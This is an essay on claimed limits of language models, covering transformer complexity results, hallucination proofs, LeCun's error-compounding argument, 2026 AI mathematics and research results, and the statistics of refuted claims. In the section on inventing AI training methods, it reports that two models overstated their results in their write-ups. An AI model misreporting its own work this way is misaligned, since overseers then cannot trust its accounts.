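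These figures show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. To test this, Merrill and Sabharwal trained networks on 100 million series of rearrangements of five objects. Doubling the length of series that a network could follow with 95% accuracy took about five more layers. A network's width is roughly the amount of information it holds about each token, and doubling the width of a six-layer network let it follow only about seven more rearrangements. Kaplan's group had found that a network's shape hardly affects its loss, but shape matters a lot on this task, so two models that predict text equally well could differ greatly in how many rearrangements they can follow.

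A chain of thought avoids the limit more simply. The 2022 theorem doesn't cover models that read their own output, as every chatbot does while it writes. A model can write down the new order of the balls after each swap, so it needs only the latest order and the next swap to continue. One or two layers are then enough. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports an experiment on a similar task in which networks without a chain of thought usually scored about 20%, no better than picking one of five numbers at random.

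Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much it helps a transformer to write different numbers of intermediate steps before answering. The table includes later results that Kolaitis and Sengupta survey.

| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
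| Proportional to *n* | The swaps, and any other task that involves a fixed number of possible states |
| A fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything that a computer can compute |

Polynomial time covers most of what people use computers for, including solving systems of linear equations and finding routes through a network. But an input of 1,000 tokens would take a billion steps at *n*³, and Merrill and Sabharwal thought running a large model that many times would probably be impractical. Their proof also uses a slightly idealised transformer with parameters chosen by hand. It therefore removes a supposed barrier but doesn't show that a trained model will do the task reliably.

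The result undermines one explanation critics gave for the failures on puzzles. Krishnan and Dziri's group both blamed the failures on models writing one token at a time. Writing this way gives a model more chances to make a mistake, but it also provides the sequence of dependent steps that a single pass lacks.

### Proofs that models must hallucinate

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) imagine a world in which every question *s* has exactly one right answer, *f*(*s*). They define a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, there is some question it answers incorrectly. This definition is much broader than the usual one, since it counts any wrong output, even a slip in arithmetic.

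Their proof uses a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century. They list all the models of some kind, at every stage of training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define the right answer to each question sᵢ, written *f*(sᵢ), so that *f*(s₀) differs from h₀'s answer to s₀, *f*(s₁) differs from h₁'s answer to s₁, and so on. This makes every model wrong at least once. If *f*(sᵢ) also differs from all the earlier models' answers to sᵢ, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

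The proof is correct, but it shows less than the title suggests. It defines the correct answers in terms of the models' own answers, so that every model gets some wrong. Facts about rivers or tax law don't depend on what a model says about them, and the theorem gives no reason to expect errors there. Even infinitely many errors may not matter. There are infinitely many questions more than a million words long, and a model could get them all wrong without any user noticing. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes a similar reply to Xu's group.

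Xu and colleagues accept that a model that always says "I don't know" never hallucinates, but their argument applies once a model answers a question it didn't see in training. They say the theorem doesn't cover models with tools, because a tool can supply information about *f* that was missing from the training examples. That is true of a database that contains the missing answers, but not of a calculator, because a model with a calculator is just a larger computer program, and someone could choose an *f* that it gets wrong too.

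The same paper lists tasks that are too long for any existing model, such as writing out every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet. For *n* = 100 there are about 10³⁰ strings. A larger model couldn't finish the list, nor could a person or a supercomputer, and a sensible answer would be to say so. Xu and colleagues conclude that language models should not make safety-critical decisions without outside safeguards. That may be good advice, but the theorem only weakly supports it, because the theorem applies equally to any other program that learns from examples.

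### Rare facts and the option to abstain

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala gave a more informative argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). It covers base models, which have only been pretrained, and facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can't infer one person's birthday from other people's, so the birthday has to be in its training data.

The proof uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the items in a large sample turned up only once, about a fifth of the next items will probably be new. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, many people's birthdays probably don't appear at all. A base model imitates text in which people state birthdays confidently, so it will state birthdays for some people whose birthdays weren't in the training text, and it will almost always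 get them wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to questions from users and to models that can say "I don't know". For *N* training examples, they proved that with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *s* is the share of examples whose fact appears only once, *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for birthdays), and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A well-calibrated model gives its answers probabilities that match how often they occur. With a billion examples, a fifth of them appearing once, and perfect calibration, the error rate must be at least about 19%. With only 10,000 examples the third term is about 0.9, so the formula guarantees nothing.

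Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a badly calibrated model could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. Post-training need not keep δ small. Kalai and colleagues therefore write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". They give a simple example of a system that doesn't hallucinate: it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know".

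They argue that hallucinations survive post-training because of how developers test models. Under ordinary marking, a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both score zero, so a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for abstaining. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, then giving one point for a right answer and deducting nine for a wrong one. A guess would then raise the expected score only if the model's chance of being right was above 90%.

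The earlier framework also defines truth narrowly. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the framework defines a fact as a statement that could occur in the source of the training text. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. This hardly matters for questions about birthdays, but it makes the framework poorly suited to judging a model that proves a new theorem.

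### How often models of 2026 are wrong

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions, uses marking close to what Kalai and colleagues recommend. Its main index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0. In April 2026 the company reported a best index of 33 and a highest accuracy of 57%. In its September results, GPT-6 Astra had the best index, 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. In a later list from the company, Gemini 4 Carbon had the best index, 54, and Fable 5.1 was still the most accurate, with 68%.

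Fable 5.1 had an index of 46 on that last list, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and left about 10% without a full answer. It therefore gave wrong answers to about two thirds of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon can't have been more accurate than Fable, so it answered at most 14% of the questions wrongly. It led because it made fewer mistakes, and probably because it abstained more often.

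A model can easily avoid hallucinating by abstaining, but that doesn't make it very useful. In September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate. It gave wrong answers to only 1% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. But it has only about a billion parameters, so it can't store many obscure facts.

Rates on other tests are much lower, and they vary with the test and its settings. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first listed hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A few hours later the figures were 2% and 9.4%, and OpenAI kept changing them. Astra's rate was well below Sol's both times, but the revision more than halved it, which is a reason not to rely on the exact number. Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life and found that several, including the GPT-5 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5, made nothing up. One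 biography is a very small test, but it shows that "inevitable" doesn't mean a model must invent something about every topic.

Marcus says that he was arguing in 2022 that more training data alone would not cure hallucinations. The evidence so far supports him, since models still hallucinate. The theorem about rare facts gives a reason to expect this, because a larger collection of text repeats some rare facts but adds new ones that appear only once. Hallucinations have become much less common, but developers have changed far more than the data, so nobody can say how far data alone would have reduced them. The theorem doesn't support his preferred explanation, that language models lack cognitive models of the world, since even a person who understands the world very well doesn't know a stranger's birthday. Such a person would usually admit this, and developers can train a language model to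 do the same.

### Errors that multiply with each token

LeCun has a more general argument against models that write one token at a time. Let *e* be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which is p^k with tokens as the steps. If *e* is 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct. PPC Land quotes slides in which LeCun concluded that language models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." A Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs are bound to err"), reproduces posts in which he wrote that training can make *e* smaller but can't eliminate the problem.

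The algebra is right, as *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts. The conclusion depends on the assumptions that each token goes wrong independently of the others and that the model can never recover from an error. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) states both assumptions explicitly.

LeCun's slides mention independence, and he called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) discusses that interview. If errors come in clusters, the formula underestimates the chance of an error-free answer. Suppose one token in a thousand is wrong, but the wrong ones come in runs of ten. About 90% of 1,000-token answers would then contain no error, instead of the 37% expected if errors were independent. But dependence can also lower accuracy. In Raju and Netrapalli's account of puzzle failures,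 accuracy on long tasks falls faster than it would with independent errors. Showing that errors are not independent is therefore not enough to refute LeCun's argument.

The assumption that errors are permanent is much weaker. The interviewer, Lex Fridman, suggested that a model might correct itself, and reasoning models now do this when they detect a mistake and go back. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of introducing an error into correct reasoning, and each later token has a 1% chance of correcting it. In the long run, the reasoning will be correct about 91% of the time (0.01 ÷ 0.011). With the same error rate, LeCun's formula gives almost zero for a long enough answer. These numbers are only an illustration, and a model that rarely detects its mistakes would do far worse.

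Outside checks help even more. Aaronson says the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by Anthropic's models and Levent Alpöge, is 17.4 million lines of Lean long. If errors were independent and permanent, a system would need an error rate below about one line in 25 million to have an even chance of writing it correctly. The models didn't need to be that accurate, because Lean rejects faulty steps and a model can try again. Few tasks have such a reliable checker, so LeCun's worry is more serious for a long report or a legal brief. There, too, researchers still have to measure how often a system catches its errors, because they can't derive this from the formula.

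### Which systems the proofs cover

LeCun's argument is not in the table below, because its assumptions don't fit a system that can correct itself.

| Limit | Model answering in one pass | Model that writes out its reasoning | System with tools | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following swaps among five objects, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ | Bound on long enough lists | Not bound | Not bound | Not bound if they can go through the list |
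| Tasks that need exponentially many steps | Bound | Bound | Bound | Bound |
| Matching every possible truth after seeing some examples | Bound | Bound | Bound, unless a tool supplies the answers | Bound |
| Avoiding false statements about rare facts | Bound if it is a calibrated base model | Not bound if it can abstain | Not bound if it can look facts up or abstain | Not bound if they abstain |

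People who have seen only some examples face the same difficulty as the models in Xu's theorem. Two hypotheses can both fit everything a person has seen but give different answers to the next question, and the person can't tell which is right, however intelligent they are. Because people share this limit, it can't show that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence.

The limit on swaps is the only one in the table that separates a language model from a person with a pencil, and it disappears when the model can write out its intermediate steps. A theorem about the systems of 2026 would have to hold for a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning, runs programs and looks things up. It would also have to cover what training produces, as well as what a network could do with ideal parameters. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that relating the formal results to trained models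 is a central challenge for the field.

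## Successes and failures in real work in 2026

None of these theorems settles what a trained model with tools can do in practice. In 2026 people used such systems on problems whose answers nobody knew, so the models could not have memorised the answers. But results from real work are harder to interpret than benchmark results, because companies decide which ones to publish, people often help, and some are hard to judge.

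The mathematics of that autumn is most relevant to the claim that language models only recombine their training data. One new theorem refutes this claim if it means that models can produce only what people have already found. The claim may well be true if it means that models build new results from known ideas, which most mathematicians also do.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function starts as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex values of *s*. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its non-trivial zeros have real part 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. For example, about 1.8 × 10²² primes lie below 10²⁴, and if the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of that number is off by no more than about two trillion.

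Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November as Lean code, with no paper. He explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

Code like this can mislead if it fails to compile, starts from a badly worded statement, redefines a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, or exploits a bug in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ruled these out within a day. Experts had already vetted the statement, which came from Lean's shared library, Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code, two programs confirmed that it proved exactly the library's statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been proved unable to accept a false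 proof.

The theorem was therefore established before anyone understood the argument. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, one specialist said that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that Lean was the only reason to take it seriously. Luke Sernau and collaborators have since produced a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). That is less than half a percent of the original length.

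Alpöge provided much of the direction. In the letter that Zvi quotes, he writes that he set out to combine two very different ideas from a simplified setting and found the right situation in which to try them. He says Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". His example is Claude's proposal to chain together about √X copies of a construction called a theta lift to study the primes up to X. He expected the number of copies to shock mathematicians. Quanta Magazine notes that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. The proof refutes the claim that a language model can't contribute new ideas to a great problem, but it doesn't show that Claude could have solved this one alone.

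The new proof combines existing ingredients, which someone who believes in recombination can point to, with a step that nobody had managed before. The argument descends from one that Stepanov used on a related problem, and a number theorist whom Torres cites thought it drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But Stepanov's method relies on a notion of multiplicity that is hard to find among the whole numbers, so the new proof had to supply a substitute.

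After earlier results, one could also suspect that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. Yudkowsky, whom Zvi quotes, argues that this result is different because people had named it in advance, more often than any other, as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI.

### A sphere that is not smoothly a sphere

Two weeks later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. An ordinary sphere is a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space, and the four-dimensional sphere is the corresponding surface in five-dimensional space. The conjecture was that if the points of a smooth space can be matched one to one with those of the four-dimensional sphere, with no tearing in either direction, then they can also be matched smoothly, without creases.

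GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) uses the function y = x³ to show that a continuous match between spaces may not be smooth. The function matches the number line with itself continuously, but its inverse, the cube root, has a vertical tangent at zero, so the match is not smooth there. Only this map is at fault, since y = x matches the line with itself smoothly. To disprove the conjecture, the model had to find a space for which every possible map fails. Mathematicians prove this with an invariant, a quantity that must be the same for any two spaces that match smoothly. If the quantity differs, no smooth match exists.

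The Lean proof does this for one space, and one counterexample is enough. It uses an invariant that counts monopoles, which are solutions to certain equations from physics. The six papers OpenAI published also contain an argument that infinitely many such "exotic" spheres exist, but the Lean proof does not cover this claim.

OpenAI attributes the papers to the model, but people had developed some of the mathematical tools. The lead paper's argument differs from the Lean proof and uses objects called lasagna modules, which the mathematician Kim Morrison had defined with two colleagues. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was thrilled to see the programme succeed, but cautioned that this argument might be wrong because it has no Lean proof yet.

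Lean certifies the formal theorem, but the paper published alongside it may contain a different argument. Torres describes a study in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found such a mismatch in OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow.

### 372 open problems in one release

OpenAI's release of 6 October is better evidence of what a model can do without an expert's help. It contained 722 papers on 372 open problems, and Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000.

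OpenAI also disclosed that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, a figure companies seldom report. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%, so it fully solved about 6% of all the problems it attempted. That rate is low, but specialists had left these problems unsolved, so even 6% is impressive for three hours' work.

Lean proofs covered 42% of the 372 results. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three other results and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues, writing at that point, consider that many repairs normal in advanced mathematics.

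One result with a Lean proof, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, came six weeks before the full version. It shows that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below 10²⁴ to roughly 10²¹, compared with two trillion under the full hypothesis. OpenAI said that the result did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which fits the recombination view fairly well. However, it also proves a new sieve, a tool for sifting out numbers with particular factors.

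The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture fits it much less well. The conjecture concerns problems that computers can solve only approximately, such as dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A standard fast method always finds a division with at least about 88% as many links between the groups as the best division has. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing a higher percentage is as hard as solving the problem exactly.

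In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports the reaction of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked towards a proof for as long as he has known her. She found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. She also wrote that the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code", unlike those researchers in the field normally use. Her judgement counts for a lot because she knows the existing methods thoroughly and would have recognised a rearrangement of them.

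The model also answered a question that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had asked in 2007: could a quantum computer carry out any operation efficiently if it had access to a suitable source of ordinary, non-quantum answers? The model proved that it could, though most specialists had expected the opposite. A system that merely repeated the views in its training data would have been more likely to try to prove that it could not.

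In an earlier case, in May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Quanta Magazine quotes the Fields medallist Tim Gowers, whose assessment seems fair, as saying that the model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but that no human should get credit for the solution itself.

### Old ciphers

Amateurs have been using ordinary AI subscriptions to read coded letters. AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) describes how the engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The letter had been unsolved for more than 200 years, and decoding it took six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

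People seem mainly to have chosen a document, given the model a copy and judged the result. Judging is fairly easy when the text is long, because a wrong key almost always produces gibberish. These solutions are only limited evidence of new ideas, because the methods for breaking old ciphers are well documented and a model may have succeeded mostly by trying them one after another.

### Inventing and judging research

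Models did much worse when the task was to improve AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that matched a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

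Two newer models did better, but their training data already included the human method, so the improvement may reflect that data more than inventiveness. They still did not fully solve the task, which suggests that coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions that humans had answered but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering on both, but the researchers who had originally answered the questions rejected both results. Two questions are a tiny sample, and researchers may be hard to please on questions they have already answered. Even so, they were well placed to spot a study that ran properly but missed the point. The paper came out before GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show how the newest agents would do.

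Models show a related weakness when they only have to choose between ideas. For *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton collected 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked models to pick the better one in each pair. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would average 50%, and with only 92 pairs it would reach 60% about one time in 25.

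Newer models have not done better on the test. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* reports a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and Astra scored below it. The test is too small to show that judgement has got worse. But GPT-6.2 Astra had just scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter, and its TASTE result doesn't suggest that this ability carried over.

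The result is a reason to distrust research that only other models have graded. *AGMAI advisory group, Millennium Problems for biology, autonomous research pipelines* (Torres, 2026) describes ScientistTwo, a Google system that writes complete papers on problems supplied by a human expert. AI reviewers score its papers higher than human papers accepted at leading conferences, but Kirgis and colleagues' human judges were much less impressed by other agents' work.

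Models are better at finding definite mistakes than at forecasting the field's progress. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page human attempt at the same problem. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Zvi recounts that when someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

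Cryptic crosswords are a more minor failure. One part of a cryptic clue defines the answer, and the rest spells it out through wordplay. In "Wolfed peanut brittle, finally gluten-free", the solver removes N, the last letter of "gluten", from PEANUT and rearranges the remaining letters to get ATE UP, which means "wolfed". Hawking (2026), in *I Gave the Hardest Cryptic Crossword I Could Find*, put five clues from a notoriously difficult Australian puzzle to three chatbots in July. Claude Sonnet 5 answered EAT UP, which has the right letters but the wrong tense.

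He gave ChatGPT 27 marks out of 50, a service called Oreate 21 and Claude 7. He gave himself 40, but he co-founded a blog about this crossword, so he is not a typical human solver. He called his marking "entirely arbitrary" and explained some of the wordplay to the chatbots as they went. He used consumer products from before GPT-6 Astra, so his scores are poor evidence about the best models at the end of the year.

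### Collins on new language

*LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, a September 2026 paper by the sociologist of science Harry Collins, gives a reason to expect language models to fail in science. Collins accepts that computers make discoveries in what he calls a closed space, where people have already fixed the rules or cleaned the data, and he counts chess, protein folding and mathematical problems as examples. Mathematical results, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months later, are therefore no objection to his view.

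Collins's main example is BACON, a 1980s program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. It found a pattern in numbers that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to decide which observations to trust and what counted as a result. Collins thinks much of science consists of such decisions.

In his account, scientists make these decisions together and need new words for what they did not foresee. Language belongs to groups, in that no one person controls where English is going and people learn a speciality by immersing themselves among those who practise it. A language model can imitate language a group has already put on the internet, so it almost passes for a member, but it takes no part when the group works out how to talk about something new.

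The distinction between cleaned and raw data is sound and applies to many announcements of AI discoveries, but it gives weaker support for a lasting limit. If scientists learn by immersion in a group, a model that works with them every day, reads their results as they arrive and argues about them might learn the same way. The essay's introduction allows for this, saying that AI can never make a genuine discovery *without* such involvement. Collins himself answers "Not yet" when he asks whether anyone can build a machine that perfectly mimics human intelligence.

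Astronomers could test Collins's claim by giving a system the raw output of a new instrument, with no list of what to look for. The system would have to separate signal from noise, introduce a concept that the field lacked, and use it to predict something. Coining a new word would not be enough, since any chatbot can do that. If other astronomers adopted the concept because it helped them in their own work, Collins's claim would be hard to defend. For the test to be fair, nobody should supply the concept in the prompt, and Collins would have to say in advance whether the astronomers' conversations with the system count as involvement.

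Nothing from 2026 quite passes. The new code in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is the closest to a new concept, but it belongs to mathematics. Moshkovitz's struggle with the paper also partly supports Collins, because the model had made something new but could not explain it to the people who would need to use it.

In physics, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who also works for OpenAI, used about 400 million tokens of GPT-6 Astra's input and output to develop a quantum theory of gravity. VentureBeat reports that other physicists still contest it. Even if the theory is right, it would not show that a model can reach the frontier of physics by itself, because a physicist led the work.

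### Whether success depends on checking

Marcus offers a simpler explanation of the pattern. He applauded the ten results of August but pointed out that mathematics has right and wrong answers and an endless supply of practice problems, whereas cancer research and military strategy do not (eWeek, *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*). Being able to check answers can help a model both in training and in use. The table compares the year's cases with this explanation.

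| Work | What people contributed | How people can check the result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Line of attack and expert guidance | By program | Proved |
| October's open problems | Mostly one prompt for each | By program for 42%, by experts for the rest | Full or partial results on 372 of about 4,000 |
| Historical ciphers | Choice of document | By reading the decoded text | Most of one long list solved |
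| New training method | The task and money for experiments | By program, after costly experiments | 15% and 2% of the human gain |
| Two unpublished research questions | The questions | By expert judgement | Both results rejected |
| Choosing between safety proposals | The proposals and labels | By expert judgement | Between below chance and 60% |
| Cryptic clues | Hints about wordplay | By working through the wordplay | 7 to 27 marks out of 50 |

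The results at the top and bottom of the table broadly fit Marcus's explanation, but the training method does not, because the models did badly even though a program could measure exactly how much each attempt had helped. The explanation might still hold if checks must use little computing power as well as be exact. A model can test a line of algebra thousands of times with the computing power needed for one training experiment. This condition is plausible, but it makes the explanation harder to refute, because there is no agreed limit on how much computing power a check can use.

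Models evidently don't always succeed at tasks whose answers are easy to check. They have struggled with cryptic crossword clues, even though a solver who has found the right answer can usually see that every letter is accounted for. Dellinger (2026), in *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs*, reports that a leading model's agent also struggled with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out, which websites mark automatically and at once.

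The proof checker Lean can reject a false step, but it can't identify which of many true steps leads towards a proof. In the October release, the model usually had to find that direction from one prompt, so it must have had some ability to pick promising steps. This is a kind of research judgement, even though it didn't extend to safety proposals. The model may have learned it by training on problems with checkable answers. If so, the question is how far such judgement extends beyond the subject in which a model learned it.

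The pattern may also partly reflect how people find out about successes. When a model proves a theorem in Lean, people know within a day. If Chandrasekaran's theory of gravity is right, physicists may need years to agree on it, and until then no list of achievements will include it. Lists compiled in 2026 would therefore over-represent work that can be checked quickly, even if models were equally good at everything. This can't explain the poor results on TASTE or the two rejected studies, because experts did judge that work.

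Some results in biology fall between success and failure. Torres reports that about 950 Claude agents searched a database of genetic sequences for 21 hours and found an unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. No program could confirm what the system was. Human scientists did all the biochemical work, and they have not yet determined what the system does.

In September, Samuel Rodriques published twelve hard problems in biology that offer a better test of Marcus's explanation. People can check each answer in an ordinary laboratory within days or weeks, which is far too slow for a model to make thousands of attempts but fast enough to give a clear result. If models solve these problems about as readily as they solved October's mathematics, fast automatic checking matters less than Marcus suggests. If they fail at most of them while continuing to prove theorems, his explanation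 will look much stronger.

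## How much a record of refuted claims should count

A long list of refuted claims about what language models cannot do can look more impressive than it is, because people don't choose the claims at random and seldom count the ones that haven't been refuted. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a forum post from June 2024, stated an inference that many people who follow language models draw from such a list: critics keep saying that models can never do some task, the next version does it, and so people "should probably be skeptical of such claims" by default. Models have done a great deal more since then, including the proofs of autumn 2026.

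### Trying old failures again

A simple example illustrates Davis's objection to Alexander's rerun. Suppose a model answers any prompt of a certain kind correctly 60% of the time, at random. A critic tries 100 prompts and publishes the 40 or so that the model got wrong. If someone gives those 40 to the same model a year later, it will get about 24 right and seem to have overcome more than half of its weaknesses, although nothing has changed. It would also fail about 24 of the 60 prompts it passed the first time, but those aren't on the critic's list.

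The objection has some force against the 2022 result. The newer GPT-3 scored 4.5 out of 6 on the prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. An unchanged model that was right 60% of the time would get at least four of the six more often than not, so Marcus had reason to suspect a fluke. GPT-4's score of 15 out of 15 is much harder to explain as luck. A model that was right 60% of the time would have a probability of 0.6¹⁵, or about 0.0005, of getting all 15 right. To have even a 5% chance of a perfect score, a model would need to be right about 82% of the time on such prompts.

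These figures assume that every error is a matter of luck. A model may instead fail the same prompts every time, and then the rerun looks quite different:

| How the errors arise | Failures among 100 prompts | Right when the same model retries them |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has a 60% chance of success | About 40 | About 24 |
| 50 prompts always right, 30 always wrong, 20 at even odds | About 40 | About 5 |
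| 60 prompts always right, 40 always wrong | 40 | 0 |

Testers can find out which case they have by running the old model twice. If its errors never vary, any success by the new model on a question the old one failed reflects a change in the model. The change might still be narrow, for instance if the developer trained the new model on the published questions.

Errors can also cluster. If the fifteen prompts fell into three groups, and the model got each group entirely right or entirely wrong, the chance of a perfect score by luck would be 0.6³, or 22%. Such clustering seems unlikely here, because the newer GPT-3 got some prompts right and others wrong on both of the critics' lists. But the number of separate cases matters even more when people use old refutations to forecast new ones.

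### Fifteen refutations or three

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a simple rule for forecasting from a run of identical outcomes. Assume that every limit claim has the same unknown probability *r* of falling, and that before seeing any evidence we consider every value of *r* from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *n* claims have fallen out of *n*, the average value of *r*, weighted by how well each value explains the run, is

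(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

If fifteen out of fifteen claims have been refuted, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 16/17, or 94%, chance that the next one will be too. The chance is 80% after three out of three and 67% after one out of one. A forecast from the single jump between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which nostalgebraist criticised, would rest on one case.

One could count fifteen prompts, Davis's six classes of problem, or only the few changes in method that seem to have brought most of the improvement, and it is not obvious which number to use. Counting prompts makes the forecast look better supported than it is, because some prompts test the same ability. The questions about keys in a pub and clothes at the dry cleaner's both test whether a model can keep track of where things are, and whatever fixed one probably fixed the other.

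It is also unclear which past claims resemble the next one. Barnett and Besiroglu's bet helps to show this because the bettors fixed its list of seven milestones in advance. By the 2026 deadline, AI had reached four milestones that were written tests and missed two that were physical, with one unclear. Laplace's general formula for the chance of another success, after *s* successes in *n* cases, is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). It gives 63% for all six clear cases, 83% for the written tests and 25% for the physical ones. If a critic claims that no AI will organise a wedding for 100 guests, it isn't obvious which percentage applies, because most of the work is email and bookings but some of it is physical, such as checking the marquee for leaks. The formula doesn't settle which past cases to count, and the estimate ranges from 25% to 83% depending on that choice.

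### Claims that nobody has settled

People remember refuted claims better than ones that still stand. According to the forum post of June 2024, some researchers argued as late as 2020 that no pure language model could ever complete "Three plus five equals". People retell that claim because it now sounds absurd, but they rarely retell a dull claim that is still true. Suppose half of 100 claims have been refuted, and people remember 80% of those but 20% of the others. They will recall 40 refuted claims and 10 that still stand, and conclude that four in five claims are refuted.

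Something similar happens with benchmarks. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) lists five tests on which scores rose steeply. MATH went from 6.2% at its release to 94.8%, and the science test GPQA from 38.8% to 79.7%. But the list illustrates the usual life of a benchmark, from release to retirement, so it includes tests that appear to fit that pattern and can't show how often benchmarks depart from it.

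Claims that still stand are also hard to count, because most of them could still be refuted. A claim that models will *never* do something can be refuted at any time but never confirmed. Anyone who counts only the settled claims of this kind will therefore find that 100% of them were wrong, however good the critics are. Counting every standing claim as correct is also a mistake, since some are only a few months old.

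Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends before all the patients have died or recovered, and they deal with it by counting how long each patient was followed. Suppose six of ten claims were refuted after an average of two years, and the other four have stood for an average of three. That makes six refutations in 24 claim-years, or one every four claim-years. At that rate, a claim that still stands has about a 22% chance of being refuted in the next year and a 71% chance within five. These chances are probably too high for claims that have already stood for a long time, because the claims that were easiest to refute will have been refuted first.

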